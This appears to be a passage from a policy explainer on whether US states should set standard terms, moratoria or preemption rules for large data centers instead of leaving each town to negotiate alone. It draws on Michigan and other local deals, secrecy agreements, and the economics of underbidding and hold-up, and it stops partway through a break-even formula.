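# Statewide Terms and Moratoria for Data Centers as an Alternative to Town-by-Town Negotiation

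## What does a data center need from a town, and who decides?

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers with its own power, cooling and network equipment. Websites, email, streaming video and AI chatbots run on these servers. A company that wants to build a large data center in the United States needs approval from a town or county, several state agencies and an electric utility. It usually also bargains with the town over local payments, tax breaks and limits on things like noise. Some states now want to replace part of that bargaining with common terms for all large projects. Some have also considered pausing permits while officials write the terms, and New York became the first to do so statewide in July 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026).

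Most of the argument concerns hyperscale data centers, the very large ones, though there is no agreed minimum size. *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the industry threshold as at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a Rockefeller Institute of Government brief, uses the same number of servers but 100,000 square feet. Power is the more useful measure for lawmakers, and the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's threshold of 100 megawatts (MW). States that write their own rules often choose 20, 50 or 100 MW, based on the most power a site can draw at once.

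A data center that draws 100 MW through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. The average American household uses 10,791 kilowatt-hours a year, so the site uses as much electricity as about 81,000 homes, which is Scott's figure. Constant full draw is an upper bound, but a reasonable one, because data centers run day and night and their demand is steadier than that of most factories.

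AI has made data centers bigger. AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel, and developers need many of them to train a model and to serve it to millions of users. *Data Center Impacts on the Environment, Public Health, and Energy Costs* (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), a staff memorandum for Colorado's legislature, traces a marked rise in data center electricity use to the arrival of GPU servers in 2017. Data centers' share of US electricity consumption rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, and a federal laboratory estimate cited in the memorandum puts it at 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Companies have preferred to put the chips in a few large sites with heavy electrical equipment and liquid cooling. Industry experts cited by Scott expect the average US data center to grow from 40 MW in 2025 to 60 MW by 2028, and some individual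 projects are already far larger.

### One project through its approvals

Project Cannoli is a Google data center of about 1,000 MW planned for Van Buren Township, Michigan, near Detroit's main airport. Its approval process shows who decides what. A second Michigan project, in Saline Township near Ann Arbor, shows what can happen when a township says no.

**Land.** No government decides whether a landowner sells to a developer. Developers commonly take an option on a site, a right to buy it at an agreed price by a set date, so that they don't have to buy if the approvals fail. In early 2026, a company called Triple Creek Associates owned the 282 acres for Project Cannoli, according to township documents cited by Planet Detroit (2026). Such deals give landowners a stake in whether the project is approved. In Saline Township, residents who planned to sell their land joined the developer's lawsuit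 against the township, according to The Livingston Post's *After initial rejection, Saline Township Board agrees to data center* (2025). The data center's eventual user may also stay anonymous at first. Van Buren Township's *Project Cannoli Data Center Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), dated January 6, identified the user only as a "Fortune 50 company". By mid-March, Michigan Public (2026) was reporting on Google's commitments.

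A data center needs zoning approval, which comes from the township in this case and from the city or county in other places. A zoning ordinance divides a community into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Most of the Cannoli site lies in a light industrial district, where the township has listed data processing centers as a "permitted use" since 2018. A permitted use is allowed by right, which means officials must approve plans that meet the ordinance. A "special land use" needs a discretionary permit, which officials may refuse or grant with conditions that the ordinance does not contain. Van Buren Township could therefore ask Google for more than its ordinance required, but it could not make zoning approval conditional on Google's agreement.

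The planning commission still had to check the site plan, including a noise study, against the ordinance. It gave final approval on October 14, 2026, by 5 votes to 1 (House 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*). One resident had objected that nobody who wrote the zoning rules had a project of this size in mind. Her point applies well beyond Michigan. According to researchers at UC Davis, most states, counties and cities had no ordinance language on data centers before the boom. Many are now rewriting their ordinances, often to replace approval by right with a special permit. Of 42 local measures that the Federation of American Scientists tracked, 33 date from 2026.

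If the existing zoning district does not allow a data center, the developer needs a rezoning. This changes the law itself, so elected officials decide. In principle, a town has the most freedom to refuse at this stage. Saline Township's board voted 4 to 1 to refuse a rezoning in September 2025, and the developer, Related Digital, sued two days later. Michigan's ban on "exclusionary zoning" prevents a local government from completely excluding a lawful land use if there is a demonstrated need for that use and suitable land for it. The township had no industrial district, which made it vulnerable to such a claim. It settled within about five weeks and let the project go ahead, which its attorney called "the lesser of two evils" (Planet Detroit, 2025). No court ruled on the claim, so it is unknown whether the refusal would have been upheld.

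**Water and sewer.** In Van Buren, the township also decides on water service, as the seller. It buys drinking water from a regional authority and will resell it to the data center, which the developer estimates will buy 2 to 3.6 million gallons a day. Engineers for the township and the authority concluded that the system could handle the load. The township also capped the site's sewer discharge at roughly 750,000 gallons a day. To pump groundwater instead, the developer would have needed approval from the state environmental department and the county health office.

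The township has no vote on state environmental permits. In August 2026, Michigan's environmental department approved permits for the builders to fill about 10 acres of wetland, and they must create at least two acres for each one lost. The backup diesel generators may also need a state air permit. States issue many such permits under powers that Congress and federal agencies have delegated to them through laws like the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Even low emissions can trigger an air permit. In Utah, a site needs an air approval order once its emissions of a common pollutant reach 5 tons a year, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026).

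The utility and its state regulator decide on a data center's grid connection. DTE Energy, the local electric company, first gave the developer a "will serve" letter committing to supply the stated load. Google then signed a 20-year power contract, which the Michigan Public Service Commission approved on October 1, 2026. A utility commission's main concern is to keep other ratepayers, the households and firms on the same system, from paying for lines and power plants built for one customer. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) records that the commission added safeguards against this when it approved DTE's contracts for the Saline project. A township can send comments but cannot set the price of power or the terms of the connection.

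The township and the state each control part of a data center's taxes. On May 19, 2026, Van Buren Township's elected board voted unanimously to halve Google's property tax for 15 years, including three years of construction, on a project with a stated cost of $7.8 billion. In return, Google is to pay the township $15.4 million for capital projects, according to the Belleville Area Independent, a local newspaper. The township could offer the abatement only because a 1974 state law lets it create industrial districts and grant abatements inside them. Only the state legislature can exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax. Michigan passed such an exemption for data centers in 2024, with conditions that include buying clean energy equal to 90% of a data center's forecast use.

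A **community benefits agreement** is a binding contract in which a developer promises the host community money or other benefits. The developer may sign with a local government or a coalition of residents' groups, though World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* finds that agreements with coalitions are still rare for data centers. Few of these contracts are called community benefits agreements. Van Buren's board approved two at the same May meeting, a memorandum of understanding with Google and a development agreement with the developer, Panattoni. According to the township supervisor, Kevin McNamara, Google loses its tax abatement if it breaks the agreement's sound provisions. Towns often make a rezoning or a utility hookup conditional on such a contract, but this site already had its zoning, so the abatement was probably the township's strongest leverage.

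These steps overlap and may not come in a sensible order. Van Buren's board settled its financial terms in May, months before the state ruled on the wetlands or the power contract.

### Why a state can change what a town bargains over

Towns in the United States get their authority from their states, and how much they get depends on whether the state applies Dillon's rule or home rule. Under Dillon's rule, named for the nineteenth-century Iowa judge John Dillon, a local government has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grant necessarily implies, and those it cannot function without. Courts resolve doubts against the town. Under home rule, the state grants local governments a general power to run their own affairs, so a town doesn't need specific permission to act, and anyone who opposes an action must point to a law that forbids it. Many states mix the two, for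 example by giving home rule to larger cities but not to counties.

Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, follows Dillon's rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state grants them. The state legislature can halt data center approvals but a county cannot, according to the Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site and not a strong authority. Counties have instead changed their zoning to require a special permit for every project.

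Home rule gives local governments limited protection. On most matters a state legislature can override local law by passing a general law, though some state constitutions reserve a few subjects to cities. Van Buren could negotiate only over matters that Michigan had authorized or left to local control. The legislature could end local abatements by repealing the 1974 act, or make it safer to refuse a project by rewriting the rule on exclusionary zoning. Other states have already limited local power. In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority takes over land-use decisions from cities and counties inside its project areas. According to the World Resources Institute, Tennessee forbids local governments to demand a community benefits agreement as a condition of state incentives or tax breaks, and Texas forbids them to require one at all. Texas cities can still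 sign voluntary agreements with developers, as El Paso has done, but being unable to require them greatly weakens the cities' bargaining position.

States that want to change the town-by-town system have three instruments.

Baseline terms are conditions that a state sets or recommends for every data center project above a given size, such as a noise limit or a duty to report water use. A state can write them into permits or require them for a tax exemption, as Michigan did with its clean energy condition. It can also publish them as a model for towns, but they aren't binding until a town adopts them.

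A moratorium is a temporary halt on permits or approvals, usually while officials study and write rules. Towns declare most moratoria, where state law allows it, but a state can impose one across its whole territory. A moratorium doesn't itself set terms, and it may expire before officials have written any.

Preemption means that a higher government's law overrides or bars the rules of a lower one. A state can replace local standards with its own baseline terms, or it can take a power away from towns without setting any terms.

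How much power baseline terms take from towns depends on whether they are a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets the least protection that residents can get, and a ceiling sets the most. The Saline settlement, for example, limits that data center's noise to 55 decibels. If a state applied that limit everywhere as a floor, a town could require a quieter 50 decibels but could not allow 60. If the limit were a ceiling, a town could allow 60 but could not require 50. A state can also make the limit both a floor and a ceiling, which leaves towns and developers nothing to negotiate on noise. Even a floor takes away a town's freedom to be more lenient, which a poor town competing for a project may value.

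## What happens when each town negotiates alone?

Until 2026, a town negotiating with a data center developer had almost no other town's contract to compare with its own. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit policy group, spent much of that year looking for such contracts and published a comparison of ten in September. Its staff started with blog posts that mentioned negotiations, searched local news for signs of a signed deal, and then tried to obtain the contract. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, which FAS published in August, describes the search for the first eight. Most of those were public but hard to find, and the others required public records requests.

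The ten come from Lancaster, Pennsylvania; Cedar Rapids, Iowa; El Paso, Texas; Pima County, Arizona; Marysville, Ohio; DeKalb, Illinois; Frederick County, Maryland; and three Missouri cities, St. Louis, Festus and Warrenton. They are not a random sample, because deals without press coverage were unlikely to turn up. Two are less settled than FAS's word "executed" suggests. For Warrenton, FAS worked from a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement, and St. Louis's conditions refer to a final agreement still to come.

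The agreements are mostly about money. Nine of the ten deal with taxes and eight with payments to the community, but only six mention water, six energy, five noise and two electronic waste. Some of the terms aren't binding. DeKalb's developer may choose whether to use clean energy. Pima County's agreement lists contributions as projections, which the developer pays at its sole discretion, and bars the county from seeking a court order to make the developer perform. Two agreements do penalize companies for missing job targets, so FAS goes too far in concluding that none has binding job requirements. By FAS's own account, El Paso can cut Meta's tax rebate if the company misses its target of 50 jobs, and Warrenton's developer owes extra payments if it creates fewer than 35 jobs in either of two phases.

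The sums vary widely. Frederick County's developer is to contribute more than $110 million. Warrenton's payments add up to about $79 million, of which the county sheriff gets $45 million and the school district $100,000. Festus gets $40 million over ten years and $5 million for a fire station, but only if the developer receives its tax abatement. Pennsylvania had a similar spread in the fall of 2026. Bolus (2026) reported in *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* that Olyphant's borough council accepted a $101 million settlement that left out the local school district. Middlesex Township approved part of a 16-building complex with a $14 million agreement, according to WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026). These projects differ in size, so the gap doesn't prove that Middlesex bargained badly, but residents can't easily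 tell whether it did.

Some towns don't get a contract. Many negotiations in Pennsylvania have focused on informal donations, which a town can't always enforce, a Columbia University lawyer told Spotlight PA (2026). Anti-bribery laws also make it hard for officials to accept a benefit explicitly in exchange for an approval. They face less legal risk when the benefit relates to a harm the project may cause, such as extra demands on the fire service.

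FAS also conducted anonymous interviews with local officials, water utility staff and community advocates in several states. Even officials with years of data center experience had learned about community benefits agreements only in the previous six months. Nearly all had wondered which other towns had faced the same questions, and they relied mainly on informal calls to find out. Water utilities and environmental advocates complained most about reporting. Without standard figures for each site, they couldn't check a data center's water use against what the developer had promised in its permit applications. Several interviewees knew of no data center that had closed, so the clauses on dismantling one are largely untested. One official, who considered tax incentives necessary, advised towns to decide whether they want data centers, where, and on what conditions before they meet a developer.

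### Lancaster, Cedar Rapids and El Paso

Lancaster is getting three data center buildings on the sites of two former printing plants. The complex can draw 100 MW and could expand to 300 MW, according to REBusinessOnline's *CoreWeave Lancaster AI Data Center*. The developer, Chirisa Technology Parks, is to pay $10 million each into an economic development fund and a city fund for sustainability and clean energy. It gets no tax breaks from the city, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*.

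A November 2025 draft of the contract, the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), sets the timing of the payments. For each of two buildings on the eastern campus, the owner pays $2.5 million into each fund when it first draws on a construction loan, and the same amount again when the building starts operating. The third building, on the western campus, adds nothing to the $20 million, although it accounts for about half of the planned floor space. Under the draft, the $250,000 that the owners pay early for a spending plan counts toward the $20 million, but Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* adds it to the total.

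Lancaster's limit on water is clear and strict. Each campus may use up to 20,000 gallons of city water a day, while the previous user averaged 100,000 to 125,000. The money is also fairly safe, because the owners must provide a bank's letter of credit or another guarantee the city accepts. The promise of 100% clean electricity is weaker, since the owners can meet it by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States.

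The draft agreement sets no noise limit in decibels, which Columbia Law School and FAS both criticize, but it does include a method for deriving one. Engineers measure the sound at nearby homes before construction, and the quietest one-hour average becomes the limit for day or night. This could be stricter than a fixed number. Enforcement is the bigger weakness, because after the first tests, the city can demand another test over complaints only once every two years.

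The city won these terms even though it had little power to refuse the project. The first building reused an existing structure, so it didn't need the planning commission's approval. The second needed approval, but the commission must approve plans that comply with the city's development ordinances (Reber, 2025, *Data center’s second phase expected to cost up to $2.5 billion*). The city council was preparing stricter zoning at the time, and officials had not decided whether it would cover the project, which probably gave the developer a reason to sign. Residents had less influence. The community group Lancaster Stands Up said it received the text two days before the council's vote.

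**Cedar Rapids** made separate deals with Google and with QTS, a data center company. Google's agreement provides $400,000 a year for each data center for 15 years, up to $36 million, according to The Gazette, a local newspaper. That ceiling implies six data centers. Google also gets a property tax exemption of roughly 70% for 20 years, according to the New Jersey Economic Development Authority's guide for towns, *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers*. The best available estimate of the site's size comes from Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids*, which uses satellite images and regulatory filings to project that the computing equipment alone will use 261 MW in the second quarter of 2027.

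QTS pays $300,000 a year into a city fund for each phase of its campus, up to a total of $18 million. The Gazette reported that its amended agreement allows seven phases and returns 70% of the property tax on each one for 20 years. FAS values that rebate at $529 million, about 29 times the most QTS will pay into the fund.

**El Paso** approved its agreement with Meta in 2023. Meta gets back 80% of its city property tax if it invests at least $800 million and creates 50 jobs. The deal runs for 35 years across all phases. Each phase has a 15-year period, of which state law allows abatements for at most ten years. FAS puts the combined city and county incentives at about $110 million for the first phase and up to $550 million for all phases. FAS lists no community fund in the agreement.

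| Deal | Payments to the community | Payments per MW | Local property tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster | $20 million | $200,000 at 100 MW, or $67,000 at 300 MW | No city tax breaks |
| Cedar Rapids, Google | Up to $36 million over 15 years | At most about $138,000, using 261 MW | About 70% off for 20 years |
| Cedar Rapids, QTS | Up to $18 million | Depend on phases, not power | 70% back for 20 years per phase |
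| El Paso, Meta | No community fund | None | 80% of city tax back, over up to 35 years |

The Google figure is an upper bound because the whole site will draw more power than its computing equipment does, and six finished data centers may need more than the 2027 projection. Lancaster also receives its money by the time the two buildings open, while Google's payments take 15 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $36 million spread evenly over that period is worth about $25 million at the start, or $95,000 per MW.

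None of these payments depends directly on power use. Lancaster gets the same $20 million even if the site triples its demand, and Cedar Rapids gets no more if Google installs more powerful chips in the same building. A town worried about power lines, cooling or backup generators may therefore see its costs grow while its income stays fixed.

El Paso also shows how hard it is to leave a deal. By spring 2026, most of the council had taken office since the 2023 vote, and many residents wanted to cancel the agreement. One member, Chris Canales, told the local television station KVIA (2026) that the city's tax revenue from the project could pass $1 billion over the term but might not justify the impacts. The city manager and city attorney replied that the city could not simply cancel (City of El Paso, *City Manager and City Attorney Statement on Meta Agreement*, 2026). Meta had already spent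 millions of dollars in reliance on the contracts, and construction had begun. The mayor, Renard Johnson, also worried about the city's reputation. He said other companies had called to ask whether the city would change their agreements too (KVIA, *City of El Paso says it can’t ‘simply cancel’ agreement with Meta*, 2026).

Meta wrote to the council on June 9 that many of its commitments were already in binding agreements with the city, the county and the local water and electric utilities (Meta (2026)). That day, after a seven-hour meeting, the council voted 5 to 3 to keep the deal (Que Onda Magazine, *El Paso City Council Keeps Meta Data Center Deal After Heated Debate* (2026)). An opinion column from the radio station KYYW said the failed motion would only have reopened negotiations. It also reported that the city's outside lawyer had warned that termination could expose El Paso to as much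 as $800 million. If so, leaving could have cost more than the incentive's maximum value. In July the council approved its first policy framework for hyperscale data centers, which applies to future projects (City of El Paso, *City Adopts Data Center Policy Framework to Strengthen Oversight* (2026)).

### Secrecy agreements

Towns also struggle to compare deals because many officials sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which require them to keep a company's information secret. In Virginia, 25 of 31 communities had at least one NDA. The University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the university, and Viktor Newby, a student there, sent public records requests to every Virginia locality with a proposed or existing data center. Their article appeared on April 30, 2025, according to the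 AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*.

Other accounts report this figure differently. LeRoy (2026), in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order*, describes the 31 as communities "with data centers", although some had only proposals. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) counts projects instead of communities. The Virginia Coalition for Open Government, which gave Bonds an award for the research, reports 31 of 35 localities, possibly from a later count. In every version, at least four in five had signed NDAs.

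Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with data center companies can be broad. One in Virginia covers "any technical or business information" that either side shares and labels confidential, according to FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. Culpeper County signed one with a party named only as "The Company". In Pennsylvania, Spotlight PA (2026) found at least eight NDAs signed by township, county and state officials. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Out of the conversation’* (2026) reports that officials or staff had also signed them in nearly half of the municipalities hosting the state's "fast track" projects.

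Companies and officials have several reasons for signing NDAs. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told Michigan Public that companies would not talk to the state without them, and that the agreements let officials bring more people into the discussions. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer Applied Digital, cited securities law. A publicly traded company's plan for a new campus can be inside information, and an NDA helps keep local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. Cummins would still rather not use NDAs "because it just feels sneaky to people".

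His company's project in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, whose first phase will draw 300 MW, shows why. Some officials signed NDAs in December 2024, and members of the local development board signed them in January 2026. The board approved the deal on April 23 with little public discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives told residents that an environmental study had found negligible effects but said they would not release it. The securities argument can justify silence before a company announces a project, but it is a poor reason to withhold an environmental study afterward.

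Secrecy also affects the price. A developer that negotiates in many places knows what each one accepted, while a local official usually knows only one offer. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, said that companies control information to keep this advantage.

Nearby West Feliciana Parish got a $10 billion data center without NDAs. The parish posted the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the signed contract on its website. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax incentives, but they know what the incentives are. This undercuts the claim that large deals require secrecy, though one case can't show that every company would accept such openness.

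Some governments now limit NDAs. In August 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania banned them on data center projects for the agencies he oversees. Pima County, Arizona, allows NDAs, but they expire 90 days before a public vote, and the county must then disclose all the details, according to the AI Now Institute.

### The patchwork developers face

Developers also complain about local bargaining, because they can't learn one set of rules and build to it. In Colorado, for example, the legislature considered two bills in 2026, one to attract data centers with a sales tax exemption and another to regulate those above 30 MW. Committees shelved both, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Data Centers in Colorado* (2026), and local governments continued to write their own rules.

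Denver, which has 50 data centers, halted development of new ones until May 21, 2027. Neighboring Aurora rejected a moratorium in August 2026 but began developing stricter operating standards. The same month, Douglas County approved a $19 million tax rebate for a data center in Parker, and Colorado Springs issued guidelines on infrastructure costs, water and noise, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom*.

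Even the counties that allow data centers set different rules. Weld County bars them from agricultural zones, requires a special review in one type of industrial zone and a site plan review in two others, and limits noise to 65 decibels at the property line. Logan County requires a special use permit for any data center of 1 MW or more. The applicant must submit a wildlife plan, notify every property owner within a mile and send the full plans to the US military, although the county has no active base. The county can then ask for more information.

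Rules that look similar may not be directly comparable. Weld limits noise to 65 C-weighted decibels, while Frederick County's agreement sets a limit of 55 A-weighted decibels. C-weighting gives more weight to low-frequency hum, so an engineer can't tell from the numbers alone whether Weld's limit is looser.

The 42 local measures FAS tracked across 24 states show the same variety. Fourteen are moratoria and 23 are zoning ordinances. Nine define "data center" in local law for the first time, but in different ways. Across the set, some places define the term by floor area and others by water or electricity use, so a building can count as a data center in one county but not in the next. Georgia has the most measures, with seven, followed by Michigan with four and Virginia with three. FAS collected the measures to compare their contents, and the list is not a national count. Local pauses have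 spread well beyond it. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 5, 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Aton also found that the variety of rules adds time and expense, and that companies face having to lobby hundreds of local governments.

A developer can also spend heavily on a project and lose it. In San Marcos, Texas, the company behind a proposed $1.5 billion campus had to restart its application after public opposition. It won a recommendation from the planning commission in January, but the city council rejected a key request, according to GovTech's *San Marcos Data Center Loses Key Vote as Hundreds Pack City Hall*. Virginia's Court of Appeals struck down the rezoning that Prince William County had approved for the Digital Gateway, the largest data center campus proposed anywhere, as the Royal Examiner reported.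 These cases show that local disputes can stop very large projects, but not how often they do or how many of those projects move elsewhere.

Developers will pay to reduce this risk. Frederick County agreed to freeze its zoning rules for the project during construction, in an exchange that included a contribution of more than $110 million from the developer. If the county later restricts the project through zoning, it automatically breaches the contract. DeKalb's developer can likewise choose whether to follow ordinances passed after the city approved its project.

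### What local bargaining does well

Some useful terms make sense only at one site. Frederick County's developer will pay for a system that supplies up to 5.3 million gallons of treated wastewater a day for cooling. Once the system works, the project's maximum allocation of drinking water falls from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000. The developer also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels where the zoning allowed 70. In Festus, some homeowners within 1,000 feet of the site can sell their homes through a buyout program. A state official writing rules for every data center would be unlikely to think of steam drifting toward a neighboring airport, which Cedar Rapids covered in a separate agreement with Google in 2026, according to NJEDA.

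Local officials can also negotiate favorable tax terms. In St. Louis, the developer agreed to seek no abatements and to pay $30 per square foot, almost $16 million in total. Under the terms FAS reviewed, the developer would owe damages if it hired fewer people than agreed or if tax revenue fell short of projections. A large city may find it easier to get such terms than a small town, but Byron, New York, with fewer than 3,000 people, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years from a 280 MW solar project, according to Columbia Law School.

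Towns may have more leverage now than when El Paso signed. *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, as opposition has grown, large technology companies have begun to promise host communities more money, less secrecy or to accept smaller tax breaks. But a town that bargains well must still enforce the contract for decades, and a small town may lack the staff to monitor a data center or the money to sue a large company.

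Competition between towns also limits what each can ask for. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found that data centers can bring a locality substantial tax revenue, but that some localities had greatly cut their tax rates on computer equipment to attract them. LeRoy, who directs the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, argues that community benefits agreements can then "whitewash bad deals", because a visible gift distracts from a larger tax break. He wants states to end the tax exemptions, protect other electricity customers and require 90 days' public notice of each project. Towns would still negotiate over local hiring, noise, power line routes and the distance from homes.

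## How would standard terms change the bargain?

If bargaining cost nothing, a state would have little reason to set terms for data centers. Suppose a data center's fans do $1 million of harm to the neighbors, and quieter fans would cost the developer $600,000. If the neighbors can forbid the noise, the developer buys the quieter fans. If the developer has a right to make noise, the neighbors can pay for the quieter fans themselves and be $400,000 better off than if they put up with the noise. The neighbors get quiet either way, and the law only determines who pays for the fans. The economist Ronald Coase made this kind of argument famous in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), though he also stressed that real bargains are costly.

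Economists call these transaction costs, meaning the expense of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. Hundreds of neighbors would struggle to agree on a sum for the fans, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Coase had already used transaction costs to explain why firms exist. As Econlib's *Ronald H. Coase* summarizes his argument, markets are costly to use, so people often produce things inside one firm instead of making many separate deals. Oliver Williamson, who built a theory of contracts on the same idea, wrote in *Transaction-Cost Economics* (1979) that it wouldn't matter how people organized economic activity if transaction costs were negligible.

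Coase thought regulation was especially likely to help when a harm affects many people, as smoke does. He also believed that economists tended to overestimate regulation's advantages. His work therefore supports statewide terms only if they save more than they cost.

Economists have also made a serious case for letting towns compete. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people can move to the town whose taxes and services suit them, which pushes towns to offer good services at a fair price. Wallace Oates added in 1972 that local governments should provide a service when tastes differ between places, central provision saves no money, and one town's choice doesn't affect its neighbors. By this reasoning, a town that minds noise less or needs revenue more should be free to accept a data center on easier terms. But Oates's condition about neighbors fails when towns bid for the same project, because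 a town that accepts a low payment reduces what the next town can ask for. The Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, likewise distinguished general competition over services and price from selective tax breaks, which don't necessarily make services more efficient.

### Repeated costs and unequal information

Each town now pays its own lawyers and engineers to write clauses on noise, water and dismantling. If 50 towns in a state each spent $200,000 on this, the total would be $10 million, much of it for the same clauses. Standard terms that halved this work would save the towns $5 million, and the state could probably write the terms for far less.

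Companies also spend money on the bidding process, including on consultants who help them choose sites. The economist Cailin Slattery studied about 400 subsidy deals that US states made with firms between 2002 and 2017. *Bidding for Firms*, her summary in Microeconomic Insights, estimates that competition raises the combined gains of firms and states by 4.3%, because firms go where governments value them most. The gain falls to 1.2% after a conservative allowance for the cost of consultants.

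Besides knowing what other towns accepted, a developer knows whether it would really go elsewhere, and the town doesn't. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 34 estimates of how often incentives change a firm's decision. He concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them, so at least three-quarters would have made a similar decision anyway. Bartik thinks many of the studies overstate the effect. A government that believes every threat to go elsewhere will mostly pay firms that would have come anyway.

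Published baseline terms would give officials something to compare an offer with. The Federation of American Scientists expects that they would also help officials judge what they can reasonably require and how to enforce it. But a state could achieve much of this by publishing every signed contract, without requiring any terms. Unequal information alone is therefore a weak argument for mandatory minimum terms. The stronger argument is that towns underbid each other even when they know what the others are offering.

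### Two towns and one data center

Imagine two equally suitable towns that want the same data center. Hosting it would cost either town $2 million a year, for expenses such as road repairs and firefighters. The developer would pay up to $7 million a year to be in this state rather than a neighboring one, perhaps because the power lines are better. Any annual payment between those amounts would leave both the host town and the developer better off.

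The first town asks for $6 million. The second offers to accept $5 million, which would still leave it $3 million ahead, and the first then lowers its price to $4 million. Both have reason to keep underbidding until the payment is close to the $2 million cost of hosting the data center. The winning town then gains almost nothing, and the developer keeps nearly all of the $5 million that the location is worth beyond the town's costs.

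Suppose the state forbids both towns to accept less than $6 million. The developer still builds, because it is $1 million better off than it would be in the next state, and the host town comes out $4 million ahead. If the state sets the floor at $8 million instead, the developer leaves and the combined $5 million gain is lost.

A floor therefore works only up to the state's location advantage, which is $7 million in this case. Below that limit, it moves money from the developer to the host without making the project more valuable. The limit is hard to find because the developer knows it best and has an incentive to understate it.

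The floor must also apply to what the town keeps after any tax abatement. If the towns can accept $6 million and return $4 million of it, they will compete on abatements and end up near $2 million again.

Towns are rarely identical, and a better site gives a town some protection. If the first town were worth $3 million a year more to the developer, say because it had a substation next door, it could hold out for up to $5 million (the second town's lowest offer plus the $3 million difference) without any help from the state. Underbidding is worst when towns are interchangeable. Data centers are more exposed to it than most large projects because they can be built in more places, as Miklian (2026) notes in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*.

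Research on other industries broadly supports this account. Slattery (2023), in *Subsidy Competition as an Auction*, argues that governments compete for firms in a way that closely resembles an auction. Using such a model, she estimated that states gave firms $40 billion in exchange for about $13 billion in gains to themselves. The final paper, Slattery (2025), concludes that states compete away the entire surplus.

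The closest evidence on a statewide floor comes from competition between localities over property tax breaks. *Race to the Bottom* (Mast 2020) uses data from New York State and finds that nearby competitors substantially increase the breaks that localities give to individual firms. In a simulation that restricted which levels of government could offer breaks, total exemptions fell by 30% and firms' locations barely changed. This suggests that a state can limit underbidding without losing many projects, though a 30% cut is a much smaller change than the increase from $2 million to $6 million in the example.

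The example also assumes that both towns want the data center, and many no longer do. Miklian identified 42 local ballot questions on data centers in the November 2026 elections, and voters took the restrictive side in every one, with between 60% and 88% of the vote. These places aren't a random sample, since a question usually reaches the ballot where people are already arguing. Still, threatening to leave gives a developer no leverage over a town that wants it gone. A floor matters more to a town like Jay, Maine, which *No Free Ride* (Schmidt, 2026) reports lost a fifth of its tax base when its largest paper mill closed. Jay has since secured a $550 million data center investment. A town that has lost that much of its tax base may accept very little if another town is bidding.

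### Hold-up

A developer loses little by walking away until it has bought land and paid for site work. After that, the town can demand more, which economists call hold-up. Suppose the developer in the example has spent the equivalent of $2 million a year on the site and can't recover it. Leaving would now mean losing that money too, so the developer would pay up to $9 million a year to stay. The town could raise its demand from $6 million to nearly $9 million, although the developer would never have come at that price. Developers who foresee this may avoid the town or insist on protection.

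Miklian applies the same reasoning to data centers, citing Raymond Vernon's 1971 work on how bargaining power shifts to a host government once a multinational company has invested. Miklian's figures suggest that developers are most exposed in the first six months, counting the month of the announcement. Among counties with a dated project announcement, 33 adopted their first restriction in that period, and nine did so in the next six months. In those early months, a developer may have bought land and signed contracts but still lack the permits that would protect it. Some restrictions are not hold-up, since some residents would refuse the project at any price.

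Developers can also use a town's earlier spending to demand better terms. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Cedar Rapids must design, pay for and build the public improvements in its agreement, while the developer pays for easements. Once the city has built the improvements, the developer could threaten to cancel later buildings unless the city offers more. Lancaster's letter of credit reduces a similar risk, because the city can collect from a bank if the developer doesn't pay.

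Contracts can handle much of this. Williamson explained in his Nobel lecture that transaction cost economics is largely about how people govern their dealings after they sign. Frederick County's zoning freeze is one contractual protection, but each town has to negotiate its own. A state could instead require that the rules in force when a developer files a complete application apply until the project is finished.

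Statewide minimum terms alone wouldn't give developers this protection, because a town could still demand more. Developers need either a cap on what towns can demand or a date after which the terms can't change. The date is better for towns, which could still ask for anything before it.

### What is a month of delay worth?

Developers may accept a higher payment if standard terms get them open sooner. The break-even point is

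*m = P / c*

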